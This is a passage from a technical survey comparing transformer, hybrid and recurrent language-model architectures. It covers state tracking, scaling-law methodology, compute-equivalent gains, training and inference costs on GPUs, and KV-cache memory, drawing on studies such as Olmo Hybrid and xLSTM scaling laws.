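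*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the architecture matters once models can reason in text. It compares Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Olmo Hybrid, which has the same size and training data. Each model has a version that answers directly and a version trained to reason first. All five tasks require tracking, most also require retrieval, and each can be made harder.

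Reasoning made by far the larger difference. In one task, the models had to work out a particle's final velocity after a chain of collisions. Both direct versions stayed near chance, with 27 to 40% correct, while the reasoning versions were almost perfect on short chains.

The architectures differed only on harder problems. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, the reasoning hybrid got 94% right and the transformer 49%. At 64 of each, the hybrid got 75%, and the transformer often reached its output limit before answering. In a task with layers of arithmetic, where each variable depended on several earlier ones, the transformer got 56% at the hardest setting and the hybrid 30%. The hybrid was also better at matching brackets in long strings, which is close to pure state tracking. But in the task most like the cup game, which asked for a value after a series of swaps, the accuracy of the two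 reasoning models fell together to chance at 64 swaps.

This is good evidence that reasoning in text can replace much of what a recurrent state would do, but the 45-point gap on the collision task shows that it can't yet replace all of it. The gap may overstate the effect of architecture, because in many failures the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, which different post-training might fix. The two models' post-training may also have differed, since only the hybrid's reasoning version has a name that identifies it as a product of supervised fine-tuning. Rawat and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and only on synthetic tasks.

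A model using chain of thought may also fail to write down a value it will need later. These tasks can't reveal this weakness because each includes a direct request for the final state. An agent editing a large program has to notice for itself that a variable's value will matter later, and if it doesn't write the value down, it has to reconstruct it from the history. A recurrent layer could track the value automatically, although it would still have to learn during training which values to keep.

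### A fair test

A toy test should begin with shuffled cups, because the tester controls everything about them. Both models should train on the same sequences, of up to 32 swaps for example, and then be tested on sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024. The tester should ask for the position of every object, since a model can sometimes guess a single position from the last few swaps. Addition on a clock is a useful control. A model that passes it but fails with cups can probably count but can't handle updates whose order matters.

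Small choices in the setup can decide the winner:

- **Form of the input.** One swap per token suits DeltaNet with the wider range, while whole shuffles suit DeltaProduct. In chess, the notation that gives only the starting and ending squares makes tracking provably hard, but standard notation also names the piece and may make it easier.
- **Random starts.** Siems and colleagues report the best of three runs, which shows what a design can learn. The median of ten or more would show what it usually learns.
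- **Room to reason.** Each model should answer once directly, once with a fixed allowance of text, and once with as much as it wants. The tester should record the total cost and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

The next step is to test the models on real code. The tester can run working programs to record a variable's value at each line, then ask each model for the value at a given line without letting it run the code. The tester can choose programs of the same length that differ in how often they reassign the variable. If one model's lead over another grows with the number of reassignments, better tracking is the likely cause.

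Long agent tasks should come last. For example, an agent might manage a warehouse for several thousand steps while orders, returns and corrections change what is on each shelf. If the agent can look up the current stock at any time, the task doesn't test tracking. Some of the state, such as which of several conflicting instructions is in force, must therefore be absent from every file and tool. Both models should have the same tools and be allowed the same amount of reasoning.

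The cleanest comparison would be between two large hybrids, one with KDA and one with Complex KDA, that differ only in the ranges of b and the gates. They would have the same memory, nearly the same speed and the same attention layers, so a difference in results would come from the updates that the wider ranges allow. The wider ranges would matter for general ability if, with both models free to reason in text, the model that has them completed at least 5 percentage points more of the unfamiliar agent tasks at equal cost, and if its lead grew with the number of state changes. A tester would need about 1,600 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference when success rates are near 50%. If the lead disappeared as soon as the models could write notes, better state tracking would make agents cheaper to run but would do little to help recurrent models reach AGI first.

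## How to compare architectures at equal compute

A design can improve at state tracking while getting worse at recall, so a lab choosing an architecture for its next large model also needs an overall measure. It mostly wants to know which design gives the better model for the same training compute. To find out, researchers train each design at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results, and check the curve against a larger run.

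### Scaling curves

The curve usually shows the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.14 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^-2.14, or about 12%. Loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase, and a common formula for it is:

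```
L(N, D) = E + A / N^alpha + B / D^beta
```

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens. The exponents are small, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If beta is 0.22, doubling the tokens removes only 14% of the last term, and halving that term takes 23 times as many tokens. Researchers therefore measure how many times as much compute the old design needs to reach the loss of the new one. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.

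The gain stays constant if the two curves have the same exponent and changes with scale otherwise. Suppose the old design's loss, excluding E, falls as C^-0.08 and the new one's as C^-0.10, where C is compute. The gain then grows as C^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

### A fair procedure

1. Train both designs on the same text, split into the same tokens. If the tokenizers have to differ, measure loss per byte instead of per token.
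2. Give each design the same number of trial runs to find its learning rate and batch size. The transformer should use a current recipe.
3. Train at least five sizes with several token budgets each, and let the learning rate fall to its final value before each measurement.
4. Match the total number of operations, including those in attention.
5. Use the fitted curves to predict the loss of a much larger pair of models, then train the pair and check.
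6. Post-train both with the same data. Then give each team the same budget to adapt the recipe to its own model, and report both sets of results.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the comparisons between tokens. For a transformer with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, these comparisons add about 15% to the training compute for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 120% for texts of 65,536 tokens.

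| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| badly tuned baseline | the transformer's loss is higher than other teams get with similar data and compute |
| different training data | the gains are concentrated in subjects that one data set covers better |
| equal parameters, unequal compute | the lead shrinks when loss is plotted against operations |
| a single size | the ranking changes at the next size |
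| several changes at once | most of the gain remains when the new layer is taken out |
| average loss only | the models tie overall but differ on repeated text |
| post-training designed for one model | the other model's lead disappears after post-training |

Siems and colleagues explicitly warn about the second error. They trained some models on 15 billion tokens of one data set and others on 45 billion tokens of another, and say that comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of architecture.

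### What the LSTM lost by

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. They had evidently learned a good deal about language but made poor use of much earlier text. This is better evidence that the LSTM's memory is weak than the 2017 results, in which much of the transformer's advantage was training speed.

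Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent models at equal parameter counts, which can mislead. For example, in the same paper, transformers that reused their layers did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but they needed more compute per parameter.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more compute LSTMs need than transformers to reach the same loss. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 levels, about 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers,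 even with an early transformer recipe.

They can account for a 3,360-fold improvement over the LSTM by 2023. The switch to transformers makes up 72% of that on a logarithmic scale (ln 352 / ln 3,360). Most of the other changes they tested, such as better normalization, each gave less than a twofold improvement, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

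The gain from replacing LSTMs grows with scale because the two curves have different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured this difference but did not explain it. Kaplan and colleagues' result suggests a possible reason. If larger models get more out of distant context, a network that can't use it falls further behind as models grow.

The factor of 352 is much less certain than the factor of 29. It is extrapolated from very small models, and a slightly different exponent would change it a lot. The LSTMs may also have had worse settings, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, so the result is weak evidence about Kimi Delta Attention or Gated DeltaNet. It does show that a small test can badly underestimate the benefit of changing the architecture,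 and a design could even look slightly worse at 30 million parameters but perform better at 30 billion.

### Early matched tests of hybrids

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same training settings. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard language tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The pure Mamba-2 model kept up with the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the context or learning from examples in it. Li and Merrill point out that the transformer and the hybrid also differed in normalization, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions, so these differences may explain some of the hybrid's gain.

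Moonshot tested Kimi Linear by comparing three models trained with the same recipe. Zhang and colleagues report MMLU-Pro scores of 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 51.0 for Kimi Linear, a hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so chance could easily explain a gap of 0.7 points but not one of 3.8. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out without repeated runs. If the scores are reliable, the choice of recurrent layer mattered more than whether the model was a hybrid.

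### Olmo Hybrid

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough comparison. The baseline, Olmo 3, uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, in three of every four layers. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in the fourth. Both models trained on nearly the same mixture of data, up to about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for the baseline, and trained at about the same speed.

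The baseline, Olmo 3, had full attention in only a quarter of its layers, so the experiment compares two ways to fill the other three quarters. It doesn't show whether the hybrid would beat a transformer with full attention in every layer.

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Olmo 3 therefore needed 1.54 times as many tokens to reach the same loss and 1.96 times as many to reach the same accuracy. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid had a loss of 2.14 and the transformer 2.17.

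To find out whether the saving depends on scale, Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and pure Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five token budgets each. When they gave all three architectures the same exponents (0.22), B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The values of A and E were too close to separate. If only B differs, the saving in tokens is:

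```
(94.9 / 83.7)^(1 / 0.22) = 1.77
```

This fits the larger run well. Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but the evidence for this growth is much weaker. The projection comes from fits that give each architecture its own exponents, and those exponents are statistically indistinguishable. At 10^22 operations, the projected difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favor, with an interval from 0.14 in its favor to 0.06 against it. The transformer curve missed the loss of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 0.034, nearly as much as the projected difference. A roughly constant saving is therefore the safer interpretation.

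Comparing architectures at one size isn't enough, because their ranking can change with size. In these small-model tests, where lower scores are better, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at a nominal 760 million parameters (0.732 against 0.747) but lost at 1 billion (0.698 against 0.682). The nominal sizes are also unreliable, since the "760 million" Gated DeltaNet hybrids had more than 930 million parameters.

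Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve a problem that neither can solve alone. A program stores a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in the list, then swaps the variables many times. The task is to return the bit that the first variable points to at the end. Tracking the swaps is the cup problem, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve if TC0 and NC1 differ, and the list is too long to fit in a recurrent model's state. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. In tests of small trained models, the hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 swaps, the longest test, while both pure designs got worse.

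They argue that such abilities explain the token savings. In their model of training, text consists of many small tasks, and an architecture that can express more of them needs fewer examples. This predicts a lower B with unchanged exponents, which is what they found. But one of their own experiments is evidence against this explanation. When they limited Gated DeltaNet to positive eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy on the variable-swapping problem fell to 57% at 128 swaps, yet its scores on ordinary text hardly changed (0.667 against 0.669 at 1 billion parameters). The ability to track swaps therefore probably doesn't cause the token savings they measured.

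After training on longer texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. Much of that 14-point lead came from the two models using different methods to extend their context. With the same method for both, the hybrid scored 76.9, a lead of 6 points. At 4,000 tokens it was 3 points behind.

Merrill and colleagues then applied most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. The first stage trains the model on worked examples of long reasoning. Later stages teach it to answer directly and to give answers people prefer.

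| Test | After reasoning stage: Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | After final stage: Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AlpacaEval (preferred answers) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell behind on hard mathematics, which is a bad sign for a forecast about AGI. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training recipe suits Olmo 3 better, which is plausible, but they did not adapt it to the hybrid to see whether the gap would close. They also found that scores depended heavily on software settings, and they stopped before reinforcement learning, where today's leading models get much of their ability in mathematics and programming.

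**Throughput.** With the standard software optimizations, the hybrid generated about 3,000 tokens per second on an eight-chip machine at a length of 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,164 for Olmo 3. But the hybrid's test scores dropped sharply. Compiling the code for speed introduces small numerical differences, and Merrill and colleagues think these build up as the model repeatedly updates its state. Without compilation, the scores recovered, but speed fell to about 1,500 tokens per second. When they stored the state at 32-bit precision, they could turn compilation back on and get similar scores, so the problem looks fixable.

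### Which words the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill compared the probabilities that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid gave to each token in the same texts, which included prose, Python code and web pages. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. Its loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, so it gave the right word about 4% more probability. On function words such as "the" and "of", its loss was 0.024 nats lower. The hybrid's advantage was still larger on content words after Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency, difficulty and position.

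The hybrid's advantage almost vanished when a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. Attention handles such copying well, so a recurrent layer has little to add. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and in a controlled test the transformer was better at closing a bracket at every distance. This seems to conflict with Rawat and colleagues' finding that their reasoning hybrid was better at matching brackets. But their strings were long and required the model to track many brackets, whereas Li and Merrill opened one region, added filler and asked the model to close it.

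The hybrid also did better on two other controlled tests, one of remembering which pronoun belonged to a person in a given role and the other of remembering which of two entities had a given attribute. Li and Merrill speculate that recurrent layers help a model follow who and what a document is about.

The breakdown is most useful for judging attention-free models. Li and Merrill compared a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model, each with about 1 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The pure recurrent model and the transformer had roughly the same average loss. The recurrent model did better on content words that did not repeat an earlier phrase. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both models with attention, which means those models gave the correct token 11 to 22% more probability. A report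 that an attention-free model has matched a transformer's loss should therefore include the loss on repeated phrases.

### The scaling curves of xLSTM

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest scaling study of an attention-free design. It covers 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with up to 8.5 x 10^22 operations in a single run. It counts the operations in attention instead of relying on the usual estimate. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute tested. Its recurrent layers need less compute than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model, and the advantage grows with the length of the training texts.

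But xLSTM's advantage may shrink as compute grows. At 22 training tokens per parameter, loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. The transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at each of the other four ratios for which Beck and colleagues report both. If the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter are taken literally, a 1,000-fold increase in compute would eliminate about a third of xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain. The differences are so small that they could be noise, but they don't suggest that xLSTM would pull further ahead at larger scales.

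The study's training recipe comes from xLSTM 7B, which may favor xLSTM, and several of its researchers work at NXAI, the company behind that model. The study also measures only loss, so it can't show whether xLSTM shares the pure Gated DeltaNet model's weakness on repeated phrases.

A lead over other recurrent designs can shrink in the same way. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained three 400-million-parameter hybrids on code. The xLSTM hybrid's lead on a programming test fell from 1.43 points after 20 billion tokens to 0.90 points after 100 billion. In time-series forecasting models, xLSTM was clearly ahead of Mamba-2 at 10 million parameters but about level with it at 80 million.

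### What a saving is worth in time

A saving in compute can be converted into time by asking how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same saving. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a saving by a factor of m is worth this many years:

```
t = ln(m) / ln(6)

m = 2:   0.693 / 1.792 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months
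```

An older estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, is 2.83-fold a year. The slower progress is, the more time a given saving is worth.

| Saving | At sixfold a year | At 2.83-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (Olmo Hybrid, loss on web text) | 2.9 months | 5.0 months |
| 1.96 (Olmo Hybrid, MMLU) | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 352 (LSTM to transformer, extrapolated) | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |

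The change from transformers to hybrids looks like a few months of progress, while the change from LSTMs to transformers was equal to years of progress. A lead of a few months could still decide which architecture reaches AGI first if two labs are otherwise level, but it is much too small to make up for a rival lab having several times the compute.

These figures are upper estimates when pretraining uses only part of a model's compute. If pretraining uses half of the compute and a hybrid halves that part, the total falls by a quarter, a saving by a factor of 1.33, which is equivalent to 1.9 months at the faster rate. But a saving in tokens matters more to a lab that is running out of good text than to one that is only short of chips. The yearly rate is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues show that it depends on the older model chosen for comparison, because some improvements are larger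 at larger scales.

An advantage that grows with scale matters more than its current size suggests. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With the exponents from the earlier example, the gain would grow by a factor of 1.42 each year, adding 2.4 months to the lead. A lab with the weaker design could not catch up just by waiting for more chips, since more compute would widen the gap. If the saving were constant, the lead would stay at a few months, and any lab could cancel it by buying somewhat more compute.

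### Where the controlled evidence stops

| Comparison | Rival to the transformer | Largest matched run | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waleffe and colleagues | hybrid and pure Mamba-2 | 1.7 x 10^23 operations | standard tasks, copying |
| Zhang and colleagues | hybrid | 2.5 x 10^22 | benchmarks |
| Beck and colleagues | attention-free xLSTM | 8.5 x 10^22 | loss |
| Merrill and colleagues | hybrid | 2.6 x 10^23 | loss, benchmarks, some post-training |
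| Merrill and colleagues | pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.0 x 10^21 | loss |

Three teams, each using a different recurrent layer, have found that hybrids do better than comparable transformers in pretraining. This is good evidence up to about 10^23 operations, but it doesn't yet extend to hard reasoning after post-training, where Olmo Hybrid's results were mixed.

Attention-free models can match or beat a transformer's average loss at up to 7 billion parameters, but they were worse at copying in both comparisons that tested it. The larger comparison used Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, and the smaller used Gated DeltaNet but only went up to 1 billion parameters. Nobody has shown an attention-free model matching a transformer on both average loss and copying at the scale of Olmo Hybrid.

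The largest run in the table used about a twelfth of the compute estimated earlier for Kimi K2. Kimi K3 is far larger than any of these models, but Moonshot has not published a matching transformer. A lab could test whether the saving is still close to 1.8-fold at four times the compute of Olmo Hybrid by training one transformer and one hybrid with 10^24 operations each. Together, the two runs would take less compute than K2 did.

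## How to judge training and running costs on real hardware

Two designs that use the same number of operations can cost very different amounts, because labs pay for chips by the hour and one design may run much more slowly. A data-center GPU can do several hundred arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one number from its main memory. It runs near full speed only when it uses each number many times, as it does when it multiplies two large matrices. When it multiplies a matrix by a single vector, it uses each matrix entry once and spends most of its time waiting for data. A design that needs fewer operations can therefore still take longer to run and cost more.

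### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at large matrix products. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

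Hooker expected specialized chips to make the hardware lottery worse. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million at the time and took two to three years to develop. It was worth building only if demand lasted more than three years, so chipmakers designed for models that were already in use.

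Evidence since 2020 partly supports this. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, inside a modern model with 7 billion parameters. It predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than a transformer trained on the same data (perplexity 14.8 against 14.9), so old recurrent networks may have lost partly because they trained slowly. But the GRU averaged only 25.2 on retrieval tests, compared with 45.5 for the transformer, and faster hardware would not close that gap. Gundlach and colleagues also found that LSTMs needed more operations than transformers to reach the same loss, which is a disadvantage at any hardware speed.

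Hooker's pessimism about specialized chips looks less justified because researchers have rewritten recurrence as large matrix products, and the strongest open-weight model now uses recurrence in most of its layers. So far, hardware has mostly determined which kind of recurrence survives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, but these models are a weak example because they usually rely on the same matrix products as transformers.

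### From single tokens to chunks

A nonlinear recurrent network has to process a text one token at a time, and each step is also a poor fit for a GPU. The chip divides a matrix product among many small processors, and each processor needs results from the others for the next token, so the results have to go to main memory and back every time. Some software makes better use of the matrix hardware by processing 16 sequences together. Mishra and colleagues calculate that if the chip has room for only four, the software fills the rest of the batch with zeros and wastes 75% of the work.

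A linear recurrence avoids waiting for the previous state because it can combine two updates into one before that state is known. In the first round of a parallel scan, every position combines its update with the one before it. Later rounds combine each result with the one two places back, then four places back, and so on, so eight tokens take three rounds and 4,096 tokens take 12. But if the scan stores the state after every token, a layer with 32 heads, each holding a 128 by 128 matrix at 2 bytes per number, needs 4.3 GB for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

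Most current models therefore use chunks. With chunks of 64 tokens, the same layer stores 64 states instead of 4,096, which takes 67 MB. For plain linear attention, the computation for each chunk is:

```
O     = Q S_old + mask(Q K^T) V
S_new = S_old + K^T V
```

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all 64 tokens, one per row. The first term of O is the contribution from earlier chunks, and the second is masked attention within the chunk, without the softmax. All of these are matrix products, which GPUs compute efficiently. The delta rule also requires solving a small system of equations per chunk, because each correction depends on the earlier ones.

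Forgetting gates make the arithmetic harder, so Kimi K3's designers changed the model to suit the chip. To compare tokens within a chunk, the software has to undo some of the forgetting by dividing by the gates. If a gate is almost zero, the result can be too large for BF16, the 16-bit number format the model uses. Tencent Tech (2026), in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, explains that K3 keeps at least 0.67% of each channel at every step. Over 16 tokens, the correction is at most about 6 x 10^34, which BF16 can still represent. The limit also lets the chip use whole matrix products where it previously had to compare tokens pair by pair. K3 can still forget almost everything in two or three steps, so the restriction probably does little harm.

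Mishra and colleagues measured the training speed of hybrids with one attention layer in eight. The table gives each hybrid's speed as a multiple of a transformer's.

| Length of text | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | Same hybrid with one nonlinear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 16,000 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 32,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 128,000 | 3.52 | 2.60 |

The hybrid is faster only beyond about 8,000 tokens, and labs often do most of their pretraining on texts no longer than that. A hybrid's saving in pretraining must therefore come mainly from learning more per token. The speed advantage matters more when a lab extends the model to long texts.

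### Solving a nonlinear recurrence by iteration

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), developed at Apple, trains nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel with Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. It starts with a guess for the states at all positions. Near each guess, it approximates the nonlinear update with a linear one, which turns the problem into a linear recurrence. A parallel scan solves this recurrence, and the solution becomes the next guess.

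In a small example, the state is a single number, the update is h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t), and the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first guess treats every previous state as zero.

```
                       h_1     h_2     h_3     h_4
first guess           0.762   0.000   0.000   0.000
after 1 iteration     0.762   0.642   0.642   0.642
after 2 iterations    0.762   0.642   0.566   0.515
after 3 iterations    0.762   0.642   0.566   0.513
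one step at a time    0.762   0.642   0.566   0.513
```

With only four tokens, the method saves nothing. Each iteration corrects at least one more position, so in the worst case it needs as many iterations as there are tokens. But in ParaRNN's networks, three iterations were enough at every length tested. For the 2,048-token texts used in training, three iterations of 11 rounds each take 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps.

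The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step version. Danieli and colleagues used it to train a GRU and an LSTM with about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, and both reached slightly lower perplexity than a transformer of similar size. The transformer still trained faster, at 520 milliseconds per step compared with 613 for the GRU (18% longer) and 715 for the LSTM (38% longer). These differences are a better guide to training cost than the 665-fold speedup, which is measured against a method that nobody would use at this scale.

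The main limitation is that the networks use diagonal matrices, so the entries of a layer's state can't influence each other inside the recurrence. This gives up some of the state tracking that makes nonlinear networks attractive, but full matrices would take far too much computation. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) puts the work per token at M³ for a full matrix and M for a diagonal one, where M is the size of the state. With 1,024 entries, a full matrix takes about a million times as much work. The iterations can also diverge when small differences in the state grow over time, according to the same paper.

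Later work has not removed these limits. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to such methods, reports that they beat step-by-step computation but their running time often still grows in proportion to the length of the text. In *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues point out that each Newton iteration for their nonlinear layer has the same form as the delta rule, so the chunk method could speed it up, but they haven't built this yet. Their layer trains one token at a time and takes about twice as long as Gated DeltaNet.

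Two other approaches use very little nonlinearity. Mishra and colleagues also run their nonlinear layer in sequence, because nobody can know in advance how many iterations Newton's method will need. But only one of their 40 layers is nonlinear, and it slowed training by at most 6%. It raised a Gated DeltaNet hybrid's average score on the long-text tests in LongBench from 23.1 to 30.4. *SDG* (2026) keeps the recurrence linear within each chunk and lets the state affect the gates only at the boundaries between chunks. Three kinds of delta-rule layer kept 85 to 89% of their training speed with this method. Both approaches look more practical for large models than a fully nonlinear network. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) is more radical and arranges the updates in a tree instead of a chain, but its evidence comes from formal-language tasks.

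### Memory during generation

Once a model is in use, memory often matters more than arithmetic. As an example, we can compare a transformer that has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 with a recurrent model that has 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, both storing 2 bytes per number.

```
KV cache per token
  32 layers x 8 heads x 128 x 2 (key and value) x 2 bytes  =  131,072 bytes
  at 1 million tokens                                      =  131 GB

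Recurrent state
  32 layers x 32 heads x 128 x 128 x 2 bytes               =  33.5 MB at any length

Equal at  33,554,432 / 131,072                             =  256 tokens
```

The cache is smaller than the state for texts of fewer than 256 tokens, but about 3,900 times as large at a million tokens. For one layer with the same attention settings, Merrill and colleagues report 128 MiB of cache at 32,000 tokens, compared with 1.05 MiB for their Gated DeltaNet layer.

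Memory limits how many users can share a chip. Suppose the model's weights take up 16 GB of an 80 GB chip and each user has a text of 100,000 tokens. The remaining 64 GB can hold four users' caches if every layer uses attention, 19 if only a quarter of the layers do, or about 1,900 recurrent states. In practice, the chip would run out of arithmetic capacity and working memory long before it reached 1,900 users. But serving more users at once lowers the cost per user, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them, though it reads each user's cache separately.

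### Why agents and reinforcement learning raise the stakes

An agent that works for hours produces a long text, and the chip rereads the whole cache for every new token. Writing 200,000 tokens with the transformer above means reading about 2.6 million GB of cache, which takes 11 minutes at 4,000 GB per second. A recurrent model would need only a few seconds to read and write its state. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the time needed to read the cache but only doubles the time needed to read and write the state.

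In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and training favors whatever worked. If generating those attempts takes 80% of the training time, making generation 2.7 times as fast cuts the total time by about half. A lab with faster generation can therefore run more training on the same chips and charge users less.

Kimi Linear removes three quarters of the cache, which can make it at most about four times as fast, and it almost reached that limit at 128,000 tokens. Olmo Hybrid was only 1.4 times as fast as Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens.

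Models without full attention can gain more. *SDG* describes models that alternate recurrent layers with attention over about the last 2,000 tokens. Under the three-way wording, these are attention-free because no layer can attend to the whole text. With a prompt of 256,000 tokens on one H200 chip, they took 1.75 to 1.91 seconds to produce the first token, while a full-attention model took 18.34 seconds. Their time for each later token hardly changed between prompts of 512 and 512,000 tokens.

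Running costs depend on the number of simultaneous requests as well as the length of the text. When Mishra and colleagues' purely recurrent model wrote 4,096 tokens after a short prompt, it was 1.45 times as fast as a transformer with one request at a time and 2.67 times as fast with 32 at once. But it used only 22% less memory, and its memory use grew almost as quickly as the transformer's with more requests. The recurrent model's fixed-size state is too small to explain that growth, so better software could probably reduce it.

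A fair comparison should use the same chip, the best available software for each design, and models of equal quality. It should cover several text lengths and numbers of users, since either can reverse the result. In *dQwen3.5* (2026), hybrids with recurrence in three quarters of their layers were slower than full-attention models on short texts. On longer texts, the smaller hybrid became faster than its full-attention counterpart, while the larger one came close but remained slower.

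### The transformer's answer

Transformers have also become much more efficient since 2017. According to Fichtl and colleagues, FlashAttention makes attention two to four times as fast, with no loss of accuracy, by reducing the use of slow memory. Storing the cache in small pages lets a server produce two to four times as many tokens in the same time. The transformer with the 131 GB cache already shares each key-value head among four query heads. Its cache would be four times as large if each of its 32 query heads had its own key-value head.

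The table shows how much further other changes shrink the cache for the same 32 layers. The compressed entries take 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, calculated from codepointer's figures for K3, and the windows cover 4,096 tokens.

| Design | At 32,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| full attention | 4.2 GB | 131 GB |
| sliding windows in three of four layers | 1.5 GB | 33 GB |
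| compressed attention in every layer | 1.2 GB | 37 GB |
| recurrence in three of four layers | 1.1 GB | 33 GB |
| recurrence in three of four layers, compressed attention in the rest | 0.3 GB | 9 GB |
| recurrence in every layer | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |

At a million tokens, a transformer with sliding windows or compressed attention needs about as much memory as a hybrid with ordinary attention. Memory alone therefore doesn't give hybrids a decisive advantage over a well-designed transformer. Hybrids can compress their attention too, but the attention layers' cache then accounts for almost all of the memory they still need.

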